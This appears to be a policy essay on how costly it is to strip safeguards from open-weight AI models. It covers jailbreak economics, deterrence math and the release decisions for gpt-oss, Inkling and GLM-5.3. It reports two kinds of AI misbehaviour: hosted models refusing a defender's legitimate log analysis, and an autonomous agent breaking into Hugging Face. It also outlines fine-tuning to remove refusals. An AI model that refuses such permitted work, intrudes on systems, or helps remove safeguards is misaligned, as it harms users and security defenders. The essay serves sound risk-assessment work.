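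Much of the improvement in hosted models came from programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and from more work on finding universal jailbreaks and blocking them quickly, neither of which protects a downloaded copy.

A provider's ability to make repairs also affects how often an attacker has to repeat the work. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes seven hours and the provider blocks each one after a month. Keeping access for a year then takes 84 hours of expert work, compared with a single seven-hour effort for a downloaded model.

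Attackers also risk less when they fail against a downloaded model. Repeated failures on a hosted service can get the attacker's account banned, but nobody is monitoring a private machine, so the attacker can keep trying. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a model that took experts seven hours to defeat on a hosted service would take nearly as long once its weights were public.

### Packaged tools

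An attacker must be in Zhang's tier 4 to change a model's weights, but only in tier 2 to run a copy that somebody else has changed. Tier 1 is enough if somebody else also hosts the copy. Neither of the attackers in Zhang's examples reaches tier 4, so evaluators who assumed that attackers must change the weights themselves would conclude that these two couldn't remove the safeguards, even though both could run an altered copy.

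Shared software has a similar effect even when nobody shares an altered model. Anyone with a copy of the tool that AISI's engineers spent two weeks improving would get the same eightfold saving. If the successful jailbreaks that experts helped Timm and colleagues collect were published, people with no expertise would gain most of the experts' advantage. Evaluators who report how much skill an attack needs should therefore say whether they mean the skill to do it first or to follow someone else.

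### AI agents as a substitute for skill

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, could reduce the need for skill even where nobody has packaged an attack. Most measured evidence comes from hacking. AISI grades its short hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 it used in July 2026, 18 were for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for people with roughly one to three years of security experience, 19 for those with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

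A longer test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, at an estimated cost of $46 a run for GLM-5.2. On average, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The network had no active defenders, which makes it easier to attack than a real one. Hosted models had gone further by then. According to AISI, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulations in spring 2026.

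There is also evidence that AI can replace some specialist knowledge of biology. In an AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote plans for a virology experiment. The odds of producing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately with AI as with ordinary internet search. In the taxonomy's terms, these studies measure how well AI substitutes for prior domain knowledge, and they provide little evidence about the technical skill needed to alter a model.

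The claim that agents will also make safeguard removal easier is an inference from these results. Removing safeguards is largely engineering work: preparing data, writing and running training code, testing the outcome and trying again. Agents already do much of this in ordinary software and machine-learning projects. If they can do it reliably when removing safeguards, an attacker who lacks the skill could pay for an agent's tokens instead. An agent that used as many tokens as GLM-5.2 did in one network test would add about $46 to the $1,200 that Anthropic estimated an experienced team would spend on computing.

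The real saving could be smaller for several reasons. A hosted agent may refuse to help, and its provider may notice the attempt. Open-weight agents are less likely to refuse, but GLM-5.2 stalled a third of the way through a long task. Even if the agent does all of the engineering, a beginner may be unable to tell whether the altered model gives correct answers or only confident ones.

In a direct test, an evaluator would give the same open-weight model to three groups: specialists, engineers who had never removed safeguards, and beginners with an agent. Each group would have to reach the same τ and κ, and the evaluator would record their hours, computing costs and success rates. If the beginners succeeded for close to what the specialists spent, skill would no longer be a separate barrier, and dollars would be a fairly complete measure of removal cost. If most of the beginners failed, a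 dollar figure from specialists would greatly understate how difficult the attack is for ordinary people.

Product certifiers face the same question. O'Donoghue lists agentic AI as a new topic for attack scores, under the time an attack takes, but an agent could also lower the expertise score. If an agent let a layperson find the invented attack in less than a day, finding it would score 2 points instead of 14. With the 5 points for repeating it, the total would fall from 19 to 7, and a model with a basic rating would lose it even though its safeguards had not changed.

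## Whom a given cost deters

A removal cost reduces risk by putting a model's dangerous abilities out of reach of people who would misuse them. In the simplest case, every attacker works alone and has no other model to turn to. The cost then deters everyone whose budget falls below it:

> share deterred = would-be misusers with a budget below the removal cost ÷ all would-be misusers

A budget here is what someone would spend on removing the safeguards, which may be much less than all the money they have. A group with $50,000 for a whole plot also has to pay for materials, travel and somewhere to work.

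This example uses an invented population of 1,000 would-be misusers, spread over Zhang's money bands. The harm figures are also invented, and one unit equals the harm from one success by someone in the poorest band.

| Budget | People | Harm from one success | Harm if all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 700 | 1 | 700 |
| $1,000–$50,000 | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| $50,000–$1 million | 40 | 25 | 1,000 |
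| $1 million–$10 million | 8 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Over $10 million | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

A removal cost of $1,000 deters 700 of these people, and a cost of $50,000 deters 950. Raising it twentyfold, to $1 million, deters only 40 more. At $1 million, the cost deters 99% of the people but prevents only 43% of the potential harm (2,700 of 6,300 units), because the ten who remain are the most dangerous. A regulator who wants fewer attacks could therefore judge the same removal cost quite differently from one who wants to avoid the worst attack.

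Nobody knows the real distribution of attackers' budgets. In the terrorism records that Zhang used, nearly all plots cost less than $50,000. If each group had to pay for removing the safeguards itself, a removal cost above that amount would have exceeded the entire budget of most of those groups.

### When one person pays for everyone

Suppose removing the safeguards costs $50,000, and 50 of the 1,000 people can afford it. If one of them publishes the altered model, the others only have to download and run it. Nearly all of them can afford to do that at the earlier estimate of about $40 an hour for a very large model, so the share deterred falls from 95% to almost nothing.

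The chance of this happening depends on how many people can pay. If n people can, and each independently has a probability s of removing the safeguards and publishing the result, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s at 2%, the example becomes:

| Removal cost | People who can pay | Chance that someone publishes | Expected number with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 300 | 99.8% | 998 |
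| $50,000 | 50 | 64% | 654 |
| $1 million | 10 | 18% | 191 |
| $10 million | 2 | 4% | 42 |

With sharing, a removal cost of $1,000 deters almost no one, though it would deter 70% of people acting alone. Sharing also makes high costs more useful than they first appeared. Raising the cost from $50,000 to $1 million keeps out only 40 people without sharing, but with sharing it lowers the expected number with access by more than 460, because far fewer people could remove the safeguard and publish the model.

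The table still overstates the protection a safeguard gives, because it includes only would-be misusers as possible publishers. Many people remove safeguards because they dislike refusals, want recognition or do security research. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about jailbreaks, which people who plan no harm may find and share. The budget to compare with a removal cost is therefore that of the richest person or group willing to publish the altered model. This may not be the richest attacker, since an intelligence agency could pay $10 million but would probably keep the model to itself.

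A critic of early fine-tuning defences estimated that an open-source community that wants models without refusals could raise $1 million or more, for example from 10,000 people giving $100 each. For a state or a large terrorist group, the critic suggested a budget of 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch, which is $3 million to $30 million for a $300 million model. The critic saw no promising way to make fine-tuning hard for attackers that rich. A researcher working on such defences accepted that they wouldn't stop anyone able to train their own model, but thought it worthwhile to stop everyone with fewer resources. The researcher added that very strong resistance would be more useful if governments could detect large training runs, because an attacker then couldn't secretly train a replacement.

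The $1 million figure is a guess about what a community could raise, and no community has needed to raise that much. Altered copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days, when removing its safeguards cost a few thousand dollars at most. People who will spend $4,400 on a hobby might not organise a collection for a project that could fail. Still, a developer who relies on a removal cost of $100,000 is assuming that nobody will raise the money for as long as the model remains dangerous.

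Users of a published model also have to pay to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a paper on the welfare effects of open release, gives the example of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its developer, Moonshot, recommends running it on at least 64 accelerator chips, which would cost $128 an hour at $2 per chip per hour. A home computer can't run the model, but someone with a few hundred dollars could rent enough chips for a short task, and several users can split the bill.

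### The next-best model

The protection a safeguard adds is also limited by the cost of switching to another model. If an equally capable model costs $4,400 to unlock, a safeguard that costs $50,000 to remove adds at most $4,400 to the cost of misuse. If the cheaper model is somewhat less capable, an attacker will pay more to unlock the better one only up to what the added capability is worth to them.

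Such alternatives soon appear. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trail hosted ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, which gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. Suppose a developer released open weights as capable as the best hosted model of the day, with a removal cost of $1 million. At that pace, another open-weight model would match its cyber skills within four to seven months. If that model's safeguards were cheap to remove, the $1 million cost would then stop protecting anyone. If a new model only equals the best open-weight models already available, its removal cost could provide no protection even at release.

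This conversion is rough because, as Commey points out, the time between two release dates is different from the time a particular attacker needs to get a working substitute. A criminal group might lack the hardware for the new model, or might have used stolen access to a hosted model months earlier. AISI's range also covers only cyber skills, and its evidence on long attacks comes from a handful of simulated networks.

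An attacker could also jailbreak a hosted model instead of unlocking an open-weight one. A jailbreak that costs $102, the earlier estimate for Grok 4.5, limits what the attacker would pay to unlock an open-weight model, but perhaps only until the provider fixes the weakness.

Developers measure marginal risk because people may have alternatives to a given model. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, releasing another model with it adds little risk, however easily its safeguards come off. But judging each release separately can miss how risk accumulates. Ten developers could each release a model slightly more capable than the last and truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the ten releases together made a large difference. A removal-cost rule has the same problem, because each model whose safeguards are easy to remove lowers the value of every other developer's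 safeguards.

### From effort to expected harm

The examples so far count people with access, but developers and regulators need to know how much harm would follow. Clymer and colleagues show how to estimate this for a hosted model in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. They consider attackers who are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they measure the attackers' time.

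The estimate starts with a set of harmful requests that represent one route to large-scale harm. Paid testers try to get the protected model to fulfil them, and the developer plots how many requests each tester gets through against the time spent getting round the safeguards. Separate tests estimate how much longer an attacker would need because of account bans. Experts then estimate how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed after a given time. The expected yearly harm is:

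> R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how attempts are spread over the time people are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over all attempts. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

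Safeguards deter people by lowering *p(t)*. A novice might need one month of work with an unprotected model to reach a 1% chance of success. If getting around the safeguards takes two more months, the novice reaches 1% only after three months, and many people will have given up by then.

These invented figures assume that safeguards triple the time needed throughout:

| Time the person will spend | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
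|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 1 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

Multiplying attempts by success rates gives 0.045 expected successes a year without AI, 0.28 with the unprotected model and 0.08 with the protected one. The unprotected model adds 0.235 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.035, so the safeguards remove 85% of the added risk. They stop the one-month group completely but only halve the success rate of the person who will spend a year.

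Clymer and colleagues limit their argument to hosted models. It is hard to extend to downloadable models because the calculation can add evasion time for each new request, but an attacker with a downloaded model removes the safeguards only once. In the example, if downloading an altered copy takes an afternoon, every entry in the last column rises almost to the figure for unprotected AI.

The safety case also depends on the developer's ability to respond to new jailbreaks. Its hypothetical developer keeps testing after release, pays for reports of new jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price drops to what a novice might spend. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the limit because attempts to cause harm take time, so a developer who responded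 within one month would keep risk below it. Once someone publishes an altered copy of an open-weight model, risk rises in the same way, but the developer cannot respond.

They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes that the number of attempts is fixed, although more people might try if a tool were easily available. It doesn't suit harms that take only a few requests or that follow within days. Even so, the model could use a removal cost in money in place of evasion time if experts could estimate how much attackers would be willing to pay.

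### A welfare model of open release

Safety cases of this kind leave out an AI model's benefits. Commey includes them in a model that compares four policies: access only through the provider, early access for chosen defenders followed by open release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

Three groups use the model. Sophisticated adversaries can look for a substitute if the developer withholds it, for instance by stealing weights or using a foreign release. Opportunists misuse a model mainly when access is easy. Defenders are the many separate people and organisations that protect software and networks. Each group obtains substitutes at a yearly rate λ (lambda), and its chance of having one by year *t* is 1 − e^(−λt). Open release therefore adds capability only in the cases where the group would still have lacked a substitute:

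> capability added = q × e^(−λt)

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group.

Commey's illustrative rates of finding a substitute are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, release has added 39% of the model's usefulness for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders, since more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. Opportunists have a rate close to zero, so release gives them nearly the full benefit. If the sophisticated adversaries' rate were instead 0.2 and the defenders' were 1.5, release would add about 3.7 times as much for the adversaries as for the defenders after one year.

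Safeguards that an expert can remove may still stop opportunists, the group that gains most from release. They also get in defenders' way, because a model that refuses to discuss an attack cannot help to analyse one. Commey's condition for when such safeguards do more good than harm compares open release with them (subscript G) and without them (subscript O):

> W_G − W_O = (δm − βfd + b_G − b_O) / ρ + I_O − I_G

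| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| W | Total welfare over time, with later years counting for less | |
| δ (delta) | Share of opportunistic misuse that the safeguards deter | 0.62 |
| m | Yearly harm from opportunistic misuse without safeguards | 0.62 |
| β (beta) | Harm prevented by each unit of defensive capability | 1 |
| f | Share of defensive capability lost to the safeguards' friction | 0.13 |
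| d | Defensive capability under open release | 1.50 |
| b | Other yearly benefits, such as privacy and competition | 0.34 with safeguards, 0.40 without |
| ρ (rho) | Discount rate, which turns a yearly amount into a total | 0.35 |
| I | One-time expected loss because nobody can recall the copies | 0.38 with safeguards, 0.52 without |

The safeguards are worth having if the result is positive. All the values come from Commey's illustrative baseline except β, for which the paper gives none. Deterrence saves 0.384 a year (0.62 × 0.62). Friction subtracts 0.195 (1 × 0.13 × 1.50), and the loss of other benefits subtracts 0.06. Dividing the net gain of 0.129 a year by 0.35 gives a total of 0.37. The smaller one-time loss adds 0.14, which brings the result to 0.51.

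With the other values unchanged, the safeguards would have to deter about a third of opportunistic misuse (δ ≈ 0.33) to make up for the trouble they cause defenders. If they deterred only a fifth, the result would be −0.23, meaning they would do more harm than good.

Removal cost affects this result through δ. The model assumes that sophisticated adversaries can always strip the safeguards, so a higher removal cost doesn't stop them. A few hundred dollars and an evening's work might deter most opportunists, which would make even a modest removal cost useful. But the equation treats δ as fixed, although it would fall if someone published an altered copy. The safeguards would then deter only people who didn't know about the copy, couldn't run it or didn't trust it. Defenders could also use the copy, which would reduce the friction *f*, but a hospital or bank may hesitate to run software that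 a stranger has modified.

There is some evidence that friction hinders users. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. According to Commey, Hugging Face's team tried to use hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The team finished the work with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, but another commentator, Papadatos, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The refusals came from hosted models, so the case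 doesn't measure *f* for an open-weight model.

The model also has a condition for an adversary, such as a state, that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model then does nothing to that adversary, and open release with safeguards is better than provider-only access when:

> Δb + Δh − Δm > ρΔI

Δ (delta) marks a change caused by release. The gain in general benefits (*b*) plus the harm that better-equipped defenders prevent (*h*), minus the added opportunistic misuse (*m*), must exceed the yearly equivalent of the added one-time loss (*I*). The argument that "China has it anyway" therefore settles only one term, and the added opportunistic misuse must still be counted.

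In Commey's fuller comparison, early access for defenders came first at the baseline values, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards. Provider-only access was third and minimally restricted weights were last. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, open weights with safeguards came first in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, provider-only access in 18% and minimally restricted weights in 7%. These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Widening the ranges raised the share for provider-only access to 32%, and narrowing them cut it to 8%. None of the inputs comes from data, and the paper lists the cost of removing safeguards among the things somebody needs to start recording.

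Early access gives defenders time, as a high removal cost can. In Commey's model, that time counts only if defenders put their protections in place before adversaries find a substitute. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similarly capable models arrived. The protection this gave depends on how many of those vulnerabilities the software's owners had fixed, and how many users had installed the fixes, by the time GLM-5.3 was available.

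### Has cheap removal caused harm?

GLM-5.3 provides a partial test of these claims, since it is a capable hacking model with weak safeguards and has been free to download since about the start of September 2026. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in early October that the test was going well, because more than a month after the release he saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He also suggested that if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, there would have been more incidents but no sudden leap in danger, and the world would have been more or less fine. He wrote that people who warned about open weights had in effect made a testable prediction, and that it looked likely to fail.

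If he is right, the deterrence models above have an error outside the removal cost. Attackers may need much more than a willing model. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of an attack that the research group Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page and then profit from the files. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays a report in The Decoder that no code ran in the simulations Anthropic used to test safeguards, so the 64% to 100% success rates measure the model's willingness to help, not whether an attack would have worked.

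Blanco also gives the main reply to Lambert, that an attack can happen without anyone linking it to a particular model. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence if such a link is unlikely. Suppose someone started with a 50% estimate that GLM-5.3 had enabled serious attacks by early October. Hearing of none should lower that estimate to 17% if investigators had an 80% chance of publicly tying such attacks to the model by then, but only to 47% if they had a 10% chance.

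The lower figure seems closer to the truth. Criminals running a model on their own machines leave no records with a provider, and the intruders in the survey Zhang used typically spent two weeks inside a network before anyone noticed. Lambert observes that most known AI-assisted attacks are attributed to hosted models in public reports. But providers of hosted models can see misuse in their logs and report it, while nobody can do the same for a downloaded model, so hosted models would appear more often in public reports even if attackers used both equally. Blanco notes that he acknowledged at the time that a real answer would take years.

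The early verdict soon looked less secure. *AISN #84*, from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), described an unusually high number of serious vulnerabilities and cyber incidents in the weeks up to 27 October, many involving AI, which led some experts to call the month "Black October". Three days later, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) covers Google's November report that state-backed groups and criminals were increasingly using generative AI, including systems of several cooperating agents, in real operations.

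These reports don't settle the dispute in the other direction. A surge in disclosed vulnerabilities partly reflects defenders finding and fixing flaws with the same tools, and an AI-assisted attack may have used a hosted model. Even if investigators traced an attack to GLM-5.3, they would learn little about removal cost unless they also knew how the attacker had used the model, since an ordinary jailbreak could have been enough for some attackers. To learn whom a removal cost deters, investigators would have to record which model an attacker used, whether someone had removed its safeguards, and whether the attacker had removed them or downloaded an already altered copy.

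## How developers have decided on open releases

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Z.ai have published the weights of large models since August 2025, and none announced a minimum cost of removing the safeguards that a model had to meet before release. OpenAI and Thinking Machines assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards and tested what the model could do afterwards. Z.ai held its weights back for two weeks of safety work on a model it considered unusually good at hacking.

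### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines a "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues left out the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from High in that category and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

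Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had a seven-figure budget for GPU time but could not build their own model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger version took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. A budget near the top of seven figures would pay for that run twice. If such an attacker still cannot build a model, the obstacle must be mostly the expertise, the data and the failed experiments behind the final run. A removal-cost threshold for gpt-oss could hardly have been higher than this budget, since anyone able to pay more could consider training a replacement.

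OpenAI carried out the attack in two stages. It first trained the model until its refusal rate on unsafe requests was close to 0%, while preserving its general abilities. It then trained one copy on biology, using web browsing and material from experts, and another on hacking, using puzzles from security competitions. OpenAI used its own training methods, which few attackers could match.

The biology tests compared the altered model with scientists who hold doctorates and have laboratory experience:

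| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below |

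On the first test, OpenAI's released version scored zero because it refused to answer. An evaluator who tested only that version would have missed that the model could outperform the experts.

OpenAI also compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had already judged to be below High. When o3's refusals were also removed, gpt-oss scored one point higher on the test of practical knowledge and lower on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests and found the two about equal on average. The margin below High may not have been large, since OpenAI was already treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

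OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with one other open-weight model, DeepSeek R1. In SecureBio's tests, the altered gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than R1. Two more open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out during the evaluation. OpenAI found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. The new models had lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, so OpenAI would have had a weaker case for release if it had decided a little earlier. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI gave the rival models no hostile training and their scores may therefore understate their capabilities.

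The original gpt-oss never refused a cybersecurity task in these tests, so the removal cost for this kind of work was zero. Training it on hacking raised its score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, to three points below o3. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

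OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release. This reasoning did not use the cost of removing the refusals, so a much higher or lower cost would have led to the same conclusion.

Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. In one change, OpenAI clarified its assumptions about attackers with few resources but left estimates of their costs for later work. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested the model but did not judge the merits of releasing it.

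Wallace and colleagues also list reasons why a real attacker might get further than they did. Their specialist training data was fairly small, and the software that let the model act as an agent was simple. They didn't try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text, though doing so might have helped more than their own method.

### Thinking Machines' Inkling

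Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. Several open-weight models already outscored it on many tests, so the company mainly asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond what those models posed. It treated this comparison as necessary but not sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of obtaining and adapting it, could make a harmful capability easier to use.

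The company tested the model, ran a fine-tuning study to bring out its worst-case capabilities, and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about self-harm and child safety. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model. FAR.AI, where Dombrowski and colleagues had built the Safety Gap Toolkit described earlier, tested for dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and hacking.

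Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes tests on versions of the model with refusals suppressed, to estimate what it could do without safeguards. The company concluded that Inkling posed no risk of "material uplift" beyond what open-weight models already offered. As with gpt-oss, this conclusion doesn't depend on how hard the refusals were to remove, but what counts as "material" is a matter of judgement.

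The card also reports how well the released version resists misuse. On FORTRESS, a safety test with adversarial prompts, Inkling scored 78%, the highest of the six open-weight models listed. This score is useful to a business that runs the model unchanged, but an attacker would start by changing it. Inkling still sometimes complied with harmful requests framed as role-play or made indirectly. The company advises users to add filters, but only users who want the protection will do so.

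Running the model isn't much of a barrier either. A compressed version fits on eight H200s, a common data-centre chip, which would cost $16 an hour to rent at $2 per chip.

Thinking Machines added a stage before the open release of its next model. In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that the model would at first be available only through Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety testing. During such a stage, it could record how customers' fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, which would be direct evidence about accidental removal of safeguards. A week is long enough to catch a serious fault, but too short to show much about what determined outsiders will be able to do in a year.

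Thinking Machines Lab made its release decision without measuring the cost of removing safeguards, but it wants research on that measurement. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, the company offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker for work on open-weight models. It asks how safeguards degrade as an attacker uses more time, data or training effort, and says the relation between an attacker's resources and the resulting risk is poorly understood. It also asks whether small, cheap experiments can predict the results of larger ones. If they can, an evaluator could estimate the effect of a million-dollar attack without paying for it.

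### Z.ai's GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it couldn't argue, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines had, that similar open-weight models already existed. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, scored 32.2% in Z.ai's tests. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had trained further to build GLM-5.3, scored 24.4%. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had aimed for a model that was better at finding flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew faster than the company intended.

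Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. Neither account of the delay mentions a test that the model had to pass before release.

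Anthropic later removed the safeguards for about $4,400 of computing, despite any changes Z.ai made during the two-week delay. The delay could still have helped defenders by giving them a short time to find and fix flaws before everyone had the same tool. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their strongest hacking models in a more lasting way, by requiring organisations to register before using them. They can do this because they don't release the weights.

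Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in response to the launch of GLM-5.3 that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives a reason to doubt this. In July, American and British government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks, and it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable hosted models, tested without safeguards, did so in 20 tasks on average. But K3 scored well below GLM-5.3 when Z.ai ran the same benchmark, so K3's failures are weak evidence that GLM-5.3 was safe to publish.

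A removal-cost rule and a worst-case rule would both have given Z.ai reason to withhold the weights, because the model's safeguards were cheap to remove and its capability exceeded that of other open-weight models. None of the three releases involved the disputed case of a dangerous model with durable safeguards.

### Where assuming removal works, and where it fails

A developer who assumes that a model's safeguards will be removed doesn't have to show that every possible attack is expensive, which no current test can do. If someone finds a way to remove gpt-oss's safeguards for ten cents, OpenAI's assessment is unaffected, because the company tested a version that had already stopped refusing. The assessment also accounts for sharing, since it assumes that people who couldn't alter the model themselves will have an altered copy. It therefore makes sense to simulate an expert attacker with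 millions of dollars, even though the danger in biology is help for novices.

Testers using this approach may fail to bring out a model's worst behaviour. Many of gpt-oss's failures in hacking had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Later software for running agents might correct some of these faults without changing the weights. Worst-case estimates, like removal costs, can therefore go out of date after release and make a model look safer than it is.

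The result also depends on how much the testers spend. In this invented example, evaluators attack three models at three budgets and score each on a test where 60 or more counts as dangerous:

| Attack budget | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 61 | 40 | 40 |
| $100,000 | 64 | 48 | 44 |
| $5 million | 66 | 62 | 55 |

If the test attack costs $5 million, a worst-case rule blocks models A and B and allows C. But making A dangerous costs only $1,000, while making B dangerous costs between $100,000 and $5 million. The rule is too strict with B if no group with that much money both wants to misuse B and has the staff to do the work, and none would publish the result. People would then lose the model's benefits because of an attack that nobody will carry out. If the test attack costs $1,000, the same rule is too lenient because it can't distinguish B from C. Reporting the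 whole table instead of its last row would show which case applies, and would amount to reporting a removal cost with a target based on danger.

Assuming that safeguards will be removed can also make a release decision too lenient. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both concentrated their worst-case tests on severe harms. A model below the High threshold can still help with fraud or harassment, and refusals that take some effort to remove may prevent much of this misuse. A developer that ignores how hard refusals are to remove has less reason to make them harder to remove.

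Comparison with other open-weight models can also be too lenient, because small increases in risk add up over many releases. Wallace and colleagues therefore ask developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI compared the altered version of gpt-oss with both its own High level and rival models. The Inkling conclusion relies more on comparison with other models. If existing open-weight models were already dangerous, a developer could use the same argument to justify releasing another.

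The two decisions to assume removal were relatively easy because the worst case was acceptable. But Wallace and colleagues write that if capabilities keep growing at a similar pace, even small open-weight models could reach High, and safe releases would then probably need new approaches, such as ways to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks. At that point, a developer who assumes removal would have to stop publishing weights, and one who wanted to rely on resistance to training would need to know how much money and effort it would take to overcome it.

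### Attackers and effort in the safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is the natural place for a developer to commit to a figure for the cost of removing safeguards, before it has a particular release to decide on. Most frameworks describe attackers and the strength of safeguards in words rather than numbers.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework bases its High level in biology on how much a model helps novices. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. The framework commits OpenAI to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from highly capable models. Refusal training alone could hardly meet that standard for an open-weight model at High, given how easily OpenAI's team removed it from gpt-oss. A removal cost could define "sufficiently". For instance, OpenAI could require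 such a model's safeguards to withstand the attacker imagined in the gpt-oss study.

A former OpenAI employee writes in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI has committed to testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task, and that there is limited evidence that it does so. The gpt-oss study is one public example of such testing. Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier releases, including models in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, for relying on refusal rates.

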